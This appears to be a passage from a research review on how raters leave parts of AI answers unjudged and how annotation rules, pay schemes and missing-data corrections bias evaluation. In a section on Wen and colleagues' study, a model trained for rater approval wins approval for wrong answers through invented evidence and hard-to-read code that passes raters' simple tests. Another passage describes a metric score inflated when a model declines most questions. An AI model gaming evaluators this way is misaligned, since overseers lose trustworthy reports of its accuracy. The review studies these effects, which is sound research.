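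The share of correct steps in PRM800K also shows how much a rated-only score depends on what raters are given. In the first phase, raters judged several alternatives for each step, and 58.6% of steps were correct. In the second, they mostly saw wrong solutions that the current reward model had scored highly, and 74.1% of steps were correct. The share of correct steps rose even though the share of solutions that ended correctly fell from 85.1% to 13.2%. Neither 58.6% nor 74.1% estimates how often the model's steps are correct in ordinary use.

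In *VersaPRM*, Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) applied similar rules to subjects such as law, biology and philosophy, with a language model as the rater. The model labelled a step "bad" if it was incorrect, unverifiable or irrelevant, and the researchers discarded everything after the first bad step. Of 84,098 solutions, 47,163 (56%) had a bad step. Because a single label covers all three faults, the labels don't show how many of those steps were false.

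The researchers checked a sample by hand and agreed with the model on 83% of the solutions it had labelled entirely correct and 70% of those it had faulted. The model had seen the correct answer to each question and detailed definitions of the labels. When the researchers removed both at once, agreement on the solutions originally labelled correct fell from 83% to 7%, but the result doesn't show how much of that drop came from removing the answer.

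The opposite rule, counting unjudged parts as good, is common in projects that check only the final answer. Every part of a solution then gets the same rating as the final answer, so a wrong step counts as good if the final answer is correct. Lightman and colleagues also trained reward models this way.

The researchers trained small reward models on identical sets of solutions to measure how much grading only the final answer weakens a reward model. One version counted a solution as correct if its final answer was right, and another only if a large process reward model accepted every step. The stricter labels produced a noticeably better reward model, which the researchers attribute to solutions that reach the right answer through wrong reasoning. Labeling each step separately worked better still. Because the large reward model stood in for human raters, the experiment measures the value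 of checking the steps, not how well people can check them.

### Forced choices

*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a dataset of 40,476 comparisons between two AI answers, with three to five raters for each. Raters chose one of six options, from "Response 1 is much better" to "Response 2 is much better", or declared both answers invalid. The form had no option for a tie or for being unable to judge.

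The project required raters of science questions to have a relevant degree and raters of code to have work experience in software. All raters could search the internet but not use language models, and they had to justify each choice in a sentence or two. A rater could therefore have looked up how clarithromycin affects warfarin, but one who still couldn't settle the question had to choose one of the answers anyway.

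To clean the data, the researchers then gave each choice a score from −3 to 3, excluding 0. For each pair of answers, they kept the three scores that agreed most. They dropped the pair if those three were still more than two points apart, or if any rater had declared both answers invalid. Otherwise they averaged and rounded the three scores. Pairs with a final score of 0 stayed in the public dataset, but the researchers didn't train reward models on them.

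This procedure can turn guesses into apparent agreement. Suppose nobody can judge a pair, and each rater picks "slightly better" for one side at random, which gives a score of −1 or 1. Three raters will all agree a quarter of the time. Otherwise the average rounds to 0 and the pair stays out of training. With four raters, at least three agree in 62.5% of cases. With five raters, at least three always agree, and the procedure keeps those three, so every such pair enters training with what looks like a unanimous preference.

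The result is worse if the guesses are biased. If 80% of raters who can't judge a pair favour the more technical answer, all three raters will agree 52% of the time, and in more than 98% of those cases they will choose the more technical answer.

The same procedure can also discard the score of the one rater who knows better. Suppose a pharmacist notices that an answer reverses the enzyme's effect and gives a score of −3, while everyone else gives 1. With five raters, the procedure drops the pharmacist's score as an outlier. With three, it drops the pair of answers. Wang and colleagues exclude large disagreements because they may mean that a task was too subjective or that raters missed something important, but in the second case the dissenting score may be the most useful one.

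Agreement in the finished dataset is high, at 0.89 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Wang and colleagues attribute this to careful recruitment, quality control, and removing outliers and disputed pairs. Because they dropped these, the figure can't show how often raters understood what they were comparing.

### Claims that a search cannot settle

Tools that score factuality automatically need similar rules. They use a language model to list the claims in an answer, look for evidence about each, and calculate a score. Some earlier tools tried to check everything, including advice and figures of speech. *VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) extracts only verifiable claims, meaning descriptions of events or states in the real world. Leaving out opinions and fiction doesn't bias a truth rate, because they can't be true or false.

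The difficulty comes at the next stage, when the tool compares each claim with up to ten Google results. To see how well this could work, three people first did the comparison themselves for 320 claims. They found that the search results supported 176 claims (55%), contradicted 9 (3%), and were inconclusive for the other 135 (42%). Because contradictions were rare, the researchers merged them with the inconclusive cases into one category, "unsupported".

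VeriScore leaves out text that can't be verified even in principle, but it penalizes a model for any claim that a search fails to settle. In the human sample, the search results contradicted 9 of the 144 claims in the merged category and were inconclusive on the rest. Leaving out the inconclusive claims would have raised the share of supported claims from 55% to 95%. Even if all the definite verdicts were right, the true share could be anywhere from 55% to 97%.

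Some of the inconclusive claims were too vague to check. One mentioned a systematic review about nicotine in a named journal without saying which review. Others joined several facts, and no search result confirmed the connection. The three people examined the same 50 claims and all agreed on 41, including 15 they judged inconclusive. Raters with the same evidence can therefore agree on what they cannot judge, which suggests that the problem was often the claim or the search results rather than one person's ignorance. A specialist with better sources might still have settled some of these claims.

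The final score combines precision, the share of an answer's claims that are supported, with recall, which depends on how many supported claims the answer contains. Deleting true claims that a search can't settle raises precision without lowering recall, so the score, like other rules that count blanks as false, can reward a model for leaving them out.

In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) tried to reproduce five methods of training models to be more factual and found other weaknesses. VeriScore and similar tools give credit for any supported claim, whether or not it answers the question. One of these methods used a reward with the same flaw, and 36% of the biographies its model wrote contained irrelevant claims. Removing such claims lowered measured precision by 4 to 15 percentage points for every method that gave long answers.

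They also found a case where leaving out blanks inflated a score. In a test of short factual questions, the model itself left the blanks by declining to answer most questions. Under a metric that ignores refusals, its score rose from 2.00 to 5.71 after training. Such a rise can happen without any new correct answers. Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 2 right. If it then declines 65 of the questions it would have got wrong, its score rises from 2% to 2 out of 35, or 5.7%.

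Partial credit is a compromise between these rules. *Nomad* (Jia, Kamboj and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI system that explores collections of documents and writes reports with citations. To evaluate the reports, a language model compares each claim with its cited sources. A claim scores 1 if a source fully supports it, 0.5 if the support is partial, and 0 if there is none. It scores 0.25 if none of the cited sources can be retrieved, and 0.3 if it has no citation.

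Jia and colleagues reason that a missing citation or an unavailable source differs from a contradiction. That is a good argument for scoring such claims above zero, but it doesn't establish how far above. Deleting a citation that fails to support a claim also has the odd effect of raising the claim's score from 0 to 0.3.

Other parts of the same system treat failed checks differently. A separate test of the numbers in a report gives a score of 0.1 when the cited source is unavailable. Before the system writes a report, a verifier splits each proposed finding into smaller claims and gives 0 to any it can't settle within a fixed number of turns. A claim that couldn't be checked can therefore score 0, 0.1 or 0.25, depending on where the check failed.

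An analyst who disagrees with a project's rule can apply a different one only if the project kept a record of which parts raters did not judge. The table compares the rules by whether they preserve this record.

| Rule | Example | Can an analyst still find the unjudged parts? |
|---|---|---|
| Leave out | VeriScore by Song and colleagues, for advice and opinions | Yes, by returning to the full answer |
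| Count as good | Final-answer grading by Lightman and colleagues, for the steps of a solution | All the steps went unjudged, and the grade doesn't show which are wrong |
| Count as bad | Lightman and colleagues, for steps that are hard to verify | No, because false steps have the same label |
| Give partial credit | Jia and colleagues, for claims whose sources are unavailable | Yes, if the project keeps the verdicts as well as the scores |
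| Force a choice | Wang and colleagues, for comparisons the rater can't settle | No, unless the rater's written reason reveals a guess |
| Discard the item | Lightman and colleagues, for tasks that raters gave up on | Yes, because the unfiltered data are public and record why each task ended |

### How often raters abstain

Few of these projects measure how often raters cannot judge an item. *An Analysis of Active Learning Algorithms using Real-World Crowd-sourced Text Annotations* (Totakura, Singh and colleagues, 2026) reports such figures. The researchers paid ten people to sort 3,000 consumer complaints about financial products into six categories, such as mortgages, student loans and debt collection. The instructions told raters to enter 0 if they weren't sure. Each rater received $120 after completing the whole set, and a 0 was a valid entry, so abstaining did not reduce their pay.

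*Risk-optimal active learning with informative abstention* (Setoudehtazangi and McLachlan, 2026) analysed the abstentions for 2,999 of these complaints, leaving out one whose text was missing. The ten raters each labelled between about 75% and 97% of the complaints. They all had the same texts and instructions, so people evidently differ in how much doubt they tolerate before they abstain, how much they know, or both.

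Raters also abstained more often on harder complaints. The researchers measured difficulty by how uncertain a statistical classifier was about which of the six categories applied, and divided the complaints into ten equal groups from easiest to hardest. Raters abstained on 2.8% of the complaints in the easiest group and 17.3% in the hardest.

This is evidence that blanks depend on difficulty, but not that they depend on truth. A complaint in this task is not true or false. The closest equivalent is its correct category, and Setoudehtazangi and McLachlan assume that abstention doesn't depend on the category once the text is known. They also use this missing-at-random assumption in a learning experiment on the same data.

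Researchers could test a version of it here, because the dataset contains a reference category even for complaints that raters skipped. For example, they could check whether raters skip complaints about prepaid cards more often than equally difficult ones about mortgages. The equivalent test for AI answers would compare how often raters skip true and false claims of similar difficulty.

Raters who rarely abstain don't necessarily know the answers. Totakura and colleagues ran the same kind of task with news articles and film plots, using different groups of raters.

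| Texts | Average accuracy | Average abstention |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer complaints | 78.6% | 7.9% |
| News articles | 74.1% | 3.4% |
| Film plots | 56.5% | 3.0% |

Raters were least accurate on film plots, yet they abstained least often on them. They may have been overconfident, but the categories may also have contributed to the errors, since many films are both comedies and dramas. Either way, almost all the errors came from raters who chose to give a label. An analyst who looked only at abstentions would have concluded that film plots were the easiest texts to judge.

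Even the highest of these averages is far below the 42% of claims that people found inconclusive when they tested VeriScore's method. In a sorting task, a rater can recognise a mortgage complaint from a few words, whereas supporting a claim requires evidence for every part of it. Abstention rates from sorting tasks are therefore a poor guide to how many claims in an expert-level answer a rater could verify.

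Agreement between raters doesn't reliably show that an answer is correct either. For 89 of the 3,000 news articles, no rater chose the reference category. One of these articles reported that currency traders were pessimistic about the dollar. Nine raters labelled it "Business" and one "Sports", but the reference category was "World". In this case, the nine raters seem more likely to be right than the reference.

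### Answers approved without a full check

The review of reference answers can also be incomplete. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) presents a test of 2,500 very difficult questions in more than a hundred subjects. Nearly 1,000 specialists wrote the questions and supplied an answer and a detailed explanation for each. In the first round of review, one to three reviewers with graduate degrees in the relevant field assessed each question. In the second, organisers and expert reviewers made the final selection.

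The instructions did not require reviewers to fully verify an explanation if that would take more than five minutes. A question could therefore enter the test with an answer that no reviewer had checked completely. In effect, the unchecked part of the explanation counted as good.

FutureHouse, a company that builds AI agents for searching scientific literature, later examined the text-only chemistry and biology questions. Using human experts and its own software, it estimated that peer-reviewed research directly contradicted 29% of the answers, with a margin of error of 3.7 percentage points.

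One disputed question is how long a single-dose ampoule of medicine may be used after someone opens it in a sterile environment, and the reference answer is one hour. FutureHouse and an independent expert concluded that the relevant pharmacy standard allows an hour only for vials, and that an ampoule must be used immediately. A reviewer who knew that the standard contains a one-hour limit could easily have approved the answer, because finding the problem required reading closely what the limit covers.

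The test's organisers responded with their own review of questions in biology, chemistry and health, and reported that experts disagreed with about 18% of the answers. The rate rose to 25% when one dissenting expert was enough to flag a question, a rule they consider close to FutureHouse's approach.

The rule for flagging a question thus accounts for about 7 of the 11 points between the two estimates. The remaining 4 points are only slightly more than FutureHouse's margin of error. They may also reflect different questions, since the organisers included health, or different standards, since a conflict with published research is not the same as a disagreement between experts.

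Both figures only approximate the share of wrong answers, because an expert may reject a correct answer, a published paper may be mistaken, and several experts may overlook the same error. Still, both reviews found problems far too often to treat the reference answers in these subjects as settled.

Neither estimate isolates the effect of the five-minute limit. Before any person reviewed a question, its author had to show that several leading language models failed to answer it. This filter favours questions with wrong reference answers, because a model that gives the correct answer to such a question appears to fail.

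The effect can be large. Suppose that 5% of the submitted questions have wrong reference answers, that the models never give those answers, and that the models answer 80% of the other questions correctly. Out of 1,000 submissions, all 50 faulty questions pass the filter, but only 190 of the 950 sound ones do. The share of faulty questions therefore rises from 5% to 21% before reviewers see any questions. More than 70,000 logged attempts produced some 13,000 questions for human review, so the real filter was about as selective.

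Prize money may have added to the problem. The organisers offered $5,000 for each of the 50 best questions and $500 for each of the next 500, and a question qualified only if the models answered it incorrectly. FutureHouse believes this incentive led to the errors by encouraging trick questions that confused even their writers and reviewers. More thorough review might have caught many of these errors, but the prizes and the qualifying rule would still have produced them.

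A fair test would randomly assign questions either to reviewers with the five-minute limit or to reviewers who must verify every step. The same independent experts would then audit all the questions, including those the reviewers rejected. Comparing the questions that reviewers checked fully with those they didn't would not be enough, because the two groups would also differ in difficulty. Reviewers can finish checking a simple explanation in five minutes but not a complicated one.

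## Experiments comparing expert and non-expert raters

Annotation records can show which parts of an answer went unjudged, but they rarely show how a more knowledgeable rater would have judged them. Researchers can test this by giving similar answers to people with different levels of knowledge, or by varying the accuracy or wording of the answers. The best-known experiments date from 2023 and 2024 and used models that are now obsolete. Those models' error rates are a poor guide to current models, but people's reading habits have probably changed less.

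### What raters pay attention to

Xu, Song and colleagues (2023), in *A Critical Evaluation of Evaluations for Long-form Question Answering*, hired experts in seven fields, including biology, economics and law. The experts chose between pairs of long answers to questions from Reddit and explained each of their 260 choices in a paragraph. The researchers compared 50 of these explanations with 50 that crowdworkers had written for an earlier project, WebGPT. The experts mentioned factuality 36 times and the crowdworkers 20 times. Completeness was the deciding factor in 12 of the experts' explanations and 6 of the crowdworkers'. The crowdworkers relied more on whether an answer was concise and specific. For both groups, the most common deciding factor was how easy the answer was to understand.

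This fits the idea that lay raters judge the qualities they can judge, but the comparison is inexact. The two groups saw different questions, and the crowdworkers' explanations were optional and about a third as long as the experts', so they had less room to mention anything. The crowdworkers also had source documents and generally judged factuality by checking whether a document supported a statement. This check covered only part of each answer.

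Later work on a larger scale suggests the same. In *LFQA-HP-1M*, Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury (2026) gathered 1.3 million preferences between long answers, largely from votes on discussion sites. For a sample of about 5,000 pairs, they scored each answer on nine qualities and estimated how well each quality predicted people's choices. Coherence and completeness were the strongest predictors, and factuality had a moderate influence. The factuality scores came from VeriScore, which has difficulty with claims that a search can't settle, and this could make factuality seem less influential than it was.

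### Planted errors and confident wording

Researchers can judge raters' accuracy more directly if they plant the errors themselves. Wu and Aji (2023), in *Style Over Substance*, had GPT-4 write twelve versions of an answer to each of 40 general questions, varying the length, the quality of the English and the number of factual errors. One answer with major errors recommended ten cups of coffee a day for stress, along with "Floga", a combination of flute-playing and yoga. The study's 377 crowdworkers compared the versions in pairs. Twenty people with master's degrees, whom Wu and Aji call experts, judged a sample of 200 pairs.

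The results use Elo ratings, a system from chess in which the difference between two ratings predicts how often one side will win. The table converts the ratings into predicted wins for the correct answer, counting a tie as half a win.

| Comparison | Crowdworkers | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Short correct answer against short answer with major errors | 55% | 76% |
| Long correct answer against long answer with major errors | 59% | 83% |
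| Short correct answer against long answer with major errors | 42% | 69% |

Crowdworkers barely favoured the correct answer when both answers were short, and they tended to prefer a long answer full of errors to a short correct one. The experts did better, although 200 comparisons are too few to measure their preferences precisely.

However, people can doubt the advice about coffee without medical training. Wu and Aji had removed questions that required special expertise, and their experts were not specialists in the subjects of the questions. Their experiment shows that people overlook errors they could have understood, which is a different problem from skipping claims they can't follow. Asking crowdworkers to judge accuracy separately from helpfulness and language did not significantly improve their ratings.

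In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Tom Hosking, Phil Blunsom and Max Bartolo instructed language models to answer assertively or cautiously, and in complex or simple language. Crowdworkers marked whether each answer contained a factual error, and the three researchers checked 300 examples themselves to estimate the true error rates. The crowdworkers underreported factual errors, especially in assertive answers. They reported more errors in cautious answers than in answers in the models' usual tone, although the researchers found fewer.

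Confident wording hid errors in this experiment, but there is no sign that complex language did. Crowdworkers reported about as many errors in complex answers as in ordinary ones, while the researchers found fewer in the complex answers.

The form required a yes or no for each type of error, so a rater who couldn't tell had to pick one. Some of these verdicts probably came from a general impression of the answer. As an attention check, the researchers included answers to a different question from the one shown. Raters marked these answers as factually wrong more often, even though they were instructed to judge facts regardless of the question.

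In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026), five of the ten domain experts who evaluated AI answers to scholarly questions worried that plausible but incorrect statements would mislead non-experts. *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) found that, on long factual answers, AI annotators with checking tools agreed with the known verdicts more often than human annotators did.

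### Answers that pass a partial check

Wen and colleagues studied how accurately people rate answers from a model trained to win raters' approval. For the reading questions, 35 people were given a passage of about 5,000 tokens and the model's argument, and had three minutes to decide which of two options was correct. For programming, ten students of computer science or electronic engineering had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run it on their own test cases.

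The table shows how often people approved a wrong answer. It covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Task and source of the training reward | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, model of people's judgements on the same task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, model of general chatbot preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

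The experiment's best-known results are the rises of 24.1 points for reading and 18.3 points for programming. In the first row's setting, 58.5% of people's verdicts on all the trained model's answers were wrong, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing. People used the full three minutes both before and after the model was trained, so they weren't making less effort.

Few people can read a passage of that length in three minutes, so the raters had to rely on the model's argument. After training, the arguments contradicted themselves less often, and raters found their invented evidence more convincing. The critics' earlier objection applies here because the model had little to improve except its persuasiveness.

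The programming task comes closer to the problem of partly understood answers. In a pilot study, raters wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. To imitate this in training, Wen and colleagues rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests available. The trained model's programs were harder to read, so raters relied on tests instead of following the logic. Training had mainly improved the part that raters checked, and wrong programs could pass every test the raters wrote. In one pair of wrong programs, the trained model's version was more convincing than the original model's, even though it passed only 26.8% of the full set of tests, compared with 58.3% for the original's.

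The reward in this task was a stand-in for human feedback, though it correlated more strongly with people's verdicts (0.59) than correctness did (0.49). All the raters were experienced Python programmers, so the results don't show how much weaker or stronger programmers would have been misled.

### Do people leave a blank or answer anyway?

Whether a rater guesses or leaves a blank depends partly on the pay. Wen and colleagues asked raters how confident they were that an answer was correct, with 50% as one option. For programs, choosing 50% paid $2, while a fully confident verdict paid $9 if it was right and $1 if it was wrong. A rater with no idea could earn $5 on average by guessing with full confidence. The researchers discouraged the 50% option on purpose and counted it as disapproval. Some of the false approvals may therefore have been guesses by raters who would otherwise have said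 they didn't know.

For decades, survey researchers have studied non-attitudes, the answers people give when they have no opinion to report, perhaps to be helpful or to avoid looking ignorant. *Position* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) reviews this work and applies it to AI training. In a 1964 study, the political scientist Philip Converse found that many people who answered the same political question months apart gave answers that were close to random. Adding an "I don't know" option to a survey can dramatically shift the distribution of answers. Well-informed people also give non-attitudes when asked questions they haven't considered before.

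Ghafouri and colleagues point out that comparing two concrete AI answers is often easier than answering an abstract political question. But judging a sentence about liver enzymes without knowing any pharmacology seems closer to answering the political question, because the rater is still asked for a verdict with no knowledge to base it on.

In one dataset, where some people rated the same exchange more than once, one person gave a chatbot's reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100. In another, 100 people rated how harmful prompts were on a scale from 0 to 100. Removing the people who rated similar prompts most inconsistently changed the majority verdict for 18.6% of prompts. The inconsistent raters were also more lenient, by about 13 points on average, so their errors did not cancel out.

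Part of that difference may come from the scale, because someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. The study also concerns harm, where there may be no correct answer. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing inconsistent raters improves reward models. A consistency check would also miss uninformed raters who approve every confident technical sentence, since they are perfectly consistent even though their approval gives no information about whether the sentences are true.

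Experts leave some answers unscored when the form allows it. Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions*, had ten physicians judge AI answers to 3,800 exam-style questions. The physicians could mark an answer correct or incorrect, or abstain if they lacked the expertise to judge it. The median physician abstained on 2.7% of answers to the easiest questions and 13.7% of answers to the hardest. For the hardest questions, the upper quartile was 41%, so physicians with the same instructions varied widely in how often they abstained. They might have abstained more if the form had not shown them a reference answer.

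Physicians abstained most often on the hardest questions, where wrong answers were also most common. The most accurate of the five models answered 75.9% of the easiest questions correctly but only 47.3% of the hardest. Philipp and colleagues exclude abstentions when they determine the majority verdict. If physicians skipped correct and incorrect answers equally often at each level of difficulty, this would raise the model's score on the easiest and hardest questions combined by only about a quarter of a percentage point. The error could be large only if physicians skipped wrong answers more often than right ones of the same difficulty.

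People who are less sure of a subject may also adopt someone else's verdict. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (Hwang, Naik and colleagues, 2026), researchers evaluated AI-written reports on questions in or near their field, and then on questions they had written about topics they knew intimately. They later reviewed cases where an AI judge had disagreed with them about whether a passage was relevant. In both settings, they kept their own verdict in 15–17% of cases. But they switched to the AI judge's verdict more often on questions that were only near their expertise, whereas on their own topics they tended to treat the difference as a matter of opinion. The study had at most five raters per setting, so this is suggestive at best. If the pattern is general, some answers on a completed form may be adopted from someone else, and they would look the same as answers based on knowledge or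 guesswork.

### Who chooses the parts to rate

Rating only part of a text need not cause bias if researchers choose the part. *LONGEVAL* (Krishna, Bransom and colleagues, 2023) studied how well long summaries matched their source documents. Raters judged 120 summaries in small units, often single clauses. The researchers then recalculated the scores using a different random subset of judgements for each rater. With half the judgements, the ranking of the summaries had a correlation of 0.89 with the full ranking, where 1 means identical order. Scores varied more between raters when each judged fewer units.

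Random selection makes the unrated units missing completely at random. If researchers had drawn 500 claims at random from the 1,000-claim example and raters had judged them all correctly, the score would be within 2.6 points of the 78% truth rate in 95% of such draws. In the original example, raters chose which claims to judge. They judged 700, and their score was 11 points too high.

Choosing claims at random only determines which ones a rater is asked to judge. A lay rater still can't judge a randomly chosen claim about a liver enzyme, and if they leave it blank, the score again covers only the claims they understand. Krishna and colleagues hired people with relevant experience, such as analysing biomedical articles, and gave them the source document. They compared partial ratings with the same raters' full ratings, so their result does not show that either set of ratings was correct.

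Hwang and colleagues had raters pick five to eight central claims from each report and check whether the cited sources supported them, while an AI judge selected its own claims. The raters and the judge agreed on which report had better-supported claims in 63% of comparisons near the raters' expertise and 53% on the raters' own topics. When both assessed the same claims in a follow-up study, agreement rose to 69%, and agreement on whether individual citations were relevant rose from about 50% to 75%. The raters had selected claims for their importance, so the experiment doesn't measure the effect of raters selecting claims they understand, but it does show that some apparent disagreement about quality comes from checking different claims.

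### Experts as a standard of truth

Measuring lay raters' mistakes requires reliable expert verdicts, which are hard to obtain. For *NewsBench* (Wilde, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), specialists with fact-checking experience used outside sources to verify claims from AI answers about political news. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, their agreement was 0.47 on a first set of about 200 claims and 0.39 on another 300.

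Most disagreements were about how strictly to read a claim. For example, experts could agree on the evidence for a claim that "most states" openly say the UN Security Council has a serious legitimacy deficit, but disagree on whether it justified "most". Raters were instructed to reserve "false" for clear contradictions and to mark ambiguous claims as true. More senior experts settled the disagreements.

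Senior fact-checkers also reviewed over 200 claims that an AI judge had called false and experts had marked true. In 60% of cases, either the AI judge was right or the claim had a real ambiguity or technical fault. For example, one claim said that all restrictions on Iran's missile programme had expired, when some remained. If researchers scored lay raters against expert labels like these, a rater who correctly rejected such a claim would be marked wrong.

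Expert labels can also fail to show which sentences the expert couldn't judge. Sachdeva, Song and colleagues (2024) had subject experts mark the faulty passages in answers to 698 questions. The scoring formula treats every unmarked sentence as free of errors, so the score rises when an expert misses an error or can't judge a sentence. When the experts chose which answer they preferred, their agreement ranged from 0.01 in physics to 0.59 in law. These figures come from only about 15% of the questions, and experts may prefer different answers without disagreeing about the facts. Xu and colleagues also found that experts weighed qualities such as completeness and factuality differently. Having experts judge one claim at a time avoids that source of disagreement.

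Researchers also need to establish who counts as an expert. *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026) tested whether people could tell if the word "they" in a text was singular or plural. Crowdworkers who had declared expertise in English were right 68.5% of the time, compared with 69.0% for those who hadn't and 80.8% for local students trained in the subject. The recruitment platform's description of expertise was probably unclear, and researchers who relied on it would have wrongly concluded that expertise makes no difference.

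### The missing experiment

No published experiment seems to have recorded which claims in an expert-level answer each rater understood and then compared the ratings with expert verdicts on all the claims. Most of the experiments above required a complete rating. A lay rater who approved a wrong answer might have misjudged the error, guessed, or never considered that part of the answer, and the data don't show which. The theory of partial observation described earlier predicts different results in each case.

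The physicians' ratings could provide a first test. All ten physicians rated the same five answers to each of 200 questions, producing about 10,000 ratings and probably several hundred abstentions. For each abstention, researchers could check whether the other nine physicians considered the answer correct, and compare abstention rates for correct and incorrect answers of similar difficulty. This would test selection among doctors judging short answers, but not among lay people reading long ones.

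A full experiment would start with answers to specialist questions, divided into claims. The researchers would pair each claim with a similarly worded claim that has the opposite truth value. For example, they might pair the claim that clarithromycin slows the breakdown of warfarin with the claim that it speeds it up. Several specialists would independently label both versions as true, false or unsettled. Each rater would then see one version, chosen at random, so any systematic difference in how often raters skip the true and false versions must come from the change in the claim and not from its topic. Errors written by researchers may be easier or harder to spot than a model's own, so the materials should also include some real model errors.

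The missing experiment would use raters ranging from lay people to specialists, and the researchers would test their knowledge instead of asking about it. Part of the rating form could follow *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences* (2026), in which 48 experts and 174 junior researchers rated ideas for research papers and recorded how familiar they were with each topic and how confident they felt about each rating. In the new experiment, raters would give the same information for every claim and answer a short question about what the claim means, because people can feel familiar with a sentence they have misread.

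The researchers would also randomly assign raters to one of three forms. On the first, raters could mark each claim true, false or "can't judge". On the second, they would have to choose true or false. On the third, they would only score the answer as a whole. After finishing, raters with the first form would go back and guess whether the claims they had marked "can't judge" were true or false, which would show whether guesses are random or lean towards approval.

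The pay scheme would have to make it worthwhile for raters to admit when they can't judge a claim. For example, they could earn $1 for a correct verdict, nothing for a wrong one, and 70 cents for answering "can't judge". A rater who wants to earn as much as possible would then answer "can't judge" whenever they were less than 70% sure of their verdict.

The main result would be the share of true claims and the share of false claims that raters choose to judge. If the two shares were equal among claims of the same difficulty, analysts would have some grounds for assuming that ratings are missing at random. The whole-answer scores would show whether reversing a claim that most lay raters can't judge changes their average score.

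Smaller effects require more raters to detect. If raters judge 35% of true claims and 10% of false ones, as with the hard claims in the 1,000-claim example, showing each version about 40 times would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. If they judge 35% and 25%, each version must be shown about 330 times, or more if each rater judges many claims. Specialists would probably be the larger expense, since having three of them check both versions of 200 claims would require 1,200 verdicts.

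## Tests of methods that learn from selectively given feedback

Specialist judgments are expensive, so researchers have looked for ways to correct for selective feedback while training a model. Most of these methods are designed to predict what people like, so they can help make answers more accurate only if people tend to rate accurate answers higher.

### Songs that people choose to rate

Recommender systems had this problem long before chatbots did. People mostly listen to music they expect to enjoy, so the songs they rate are not typical of the songs they could have rated. In 2009, Benjamin Marlin and Richard Zemel studied data from Yahoo's music service, where some users had also rated songs picked at random. The random songs got much lower ratings than the ones users had chosen. In 2016, Tobias Schnabel and colleagues trained recommender systems with inverse-probability weighting, which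 makes a rating count for more if the user was unlikely to rate that item. Their weighted system predicted ratings of randomly chosen items better than an unweighted one did.

Both studies used ratings of randomly chosen items as a fair test. This works for songs because anyone can listen to an unfamiliar song and say whether they like it, but lay raters can't judge an unfamiliar technical claim just by reading it.

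### Learning from copied answers

Chatbot users seldom fill in rating forms, but they do copy, share or click on answers. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents ImplicitRM, a method for training a reward model on this kind of feedback.

Copying shows which answers people liked, but nothing directly shows which ones they disliked. A user may find an answer useful and close the window without copying it. Not copying also means different things in different settings. People often copy a good answer to a factual question into a document, but they rarely copy part of a casual conversation, however much they enjoyed it.

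ImplicitRM therefore assumes that a user copies an answer only if they liked it and were going to act on an answer they liked. These two conditions give four groups, and only the group that meets both produces copies.

| | User would act on a good answer | User would not act |
|---|---|---|
| User liked the answer | Copied | Not copied |
| User disliked the answer | Not copied | Not copied |

Let p be the estimated chance that the user liked the answer and a the estimated chance that the user would act. If the user didn't copy the answer, the chance that they liked it anyway is

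p(1 − a) / (1 − pa).

Suppose p, the chance that the user liked an answer, is 80% for both an answer to a factual question and a reply in a casual chat. Suppose also that users copy 90% of the factual answers they like, 10% of the chat replies they like, and nothing they dislike. If users copy neither answer, the chance that they liked it falls to 29% for the factual answer but only to 78% for the chat reply. A method that counted both as disliked would usually be wrong about the chat reply.

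Training uses these chances as partial labels, so the uncopied factual answer counts as 29% liked and 71% disliked. Two small networks on top of a language model estimate p and a from the text. Training alternates between recalculating the partial labels and updating the networks. The network that estimates p becomes the reward model.

Wang and colleagues prove that this training objective is unbiased if the estimated group probabilities are correct, meaning that on average it equals the objective they would have used if they had known what every user thought.

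That condition is hard to meet, because the copies show only the product of p and a. If users copy 40% of some kind of answer, they might like 80% of those answers and act on half of the ones they like, or like half and act on 80% of those. Both explanations fit the data equally well. The formulas treat p and a symmetrically, so swapping the two networks would leave the overall objective unchanged. Separating liking from acting therefore depends on something besides the copies, such as the networks' starting values or what the language model already represents about good answers. Selection models without an exclusion restriction have the same weakness.

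Wang and colleagues simulated the feedback using ratings from three public datasets: helpfulness in HelpSteer, overall quality in UltraFeedback and severity of harm in PKU-SafeRLHF. They reduced each rating to positive or negative. They then made each answer's chance of receiving feedback depend on its actual rating, and hid everything except the positive feedback. The test data kept all their ratings.

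The table shows R², the share of the variation in the actual ratings that each method's predictions explain.

| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count every silence as dislike | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.55 |
| Inverse-probability weighting | 0.06 | 0.15 | 0.59 |
| Best of 14 existing corrections | 0.28 | 0.48 | 0.75 |
| ImplicitRM | 0.31 | 0.52 | 0.79 |

ImplicitRM did far better than treating missing feedback as dislike, but its lead over the best existing correction was only 0.03 to 0.05. It had the lowest root-mean-square error on all three datasets, but the lowest average absolute error only on PKU-SafeRLHF. SelectMix, another method, had a lower average absolute error on the other two.

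Many existing corrections come from recommender systems and tend to solve only half of the problem. Inverse-probability weighting adjusts for some answers attracting more feedback than others, but in these tests it still counted silence as dislike. Other methods allow for satisfied users who stay silent, but assume that such users are equally common for every uncopied answer. When Wang and colleagues removed one half of their own correction, R² on PKU-SafeRLHF fell from 0.79 to 0.68 or 0.65, depending on which half they removed.

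The correction helped most when feedback was rare. On UltraFeedback, ImplicitRM's R² was about 0.65 higher than the naive method's when 10% of liked answers received feedback, and about 0.10 higher when 90% did.

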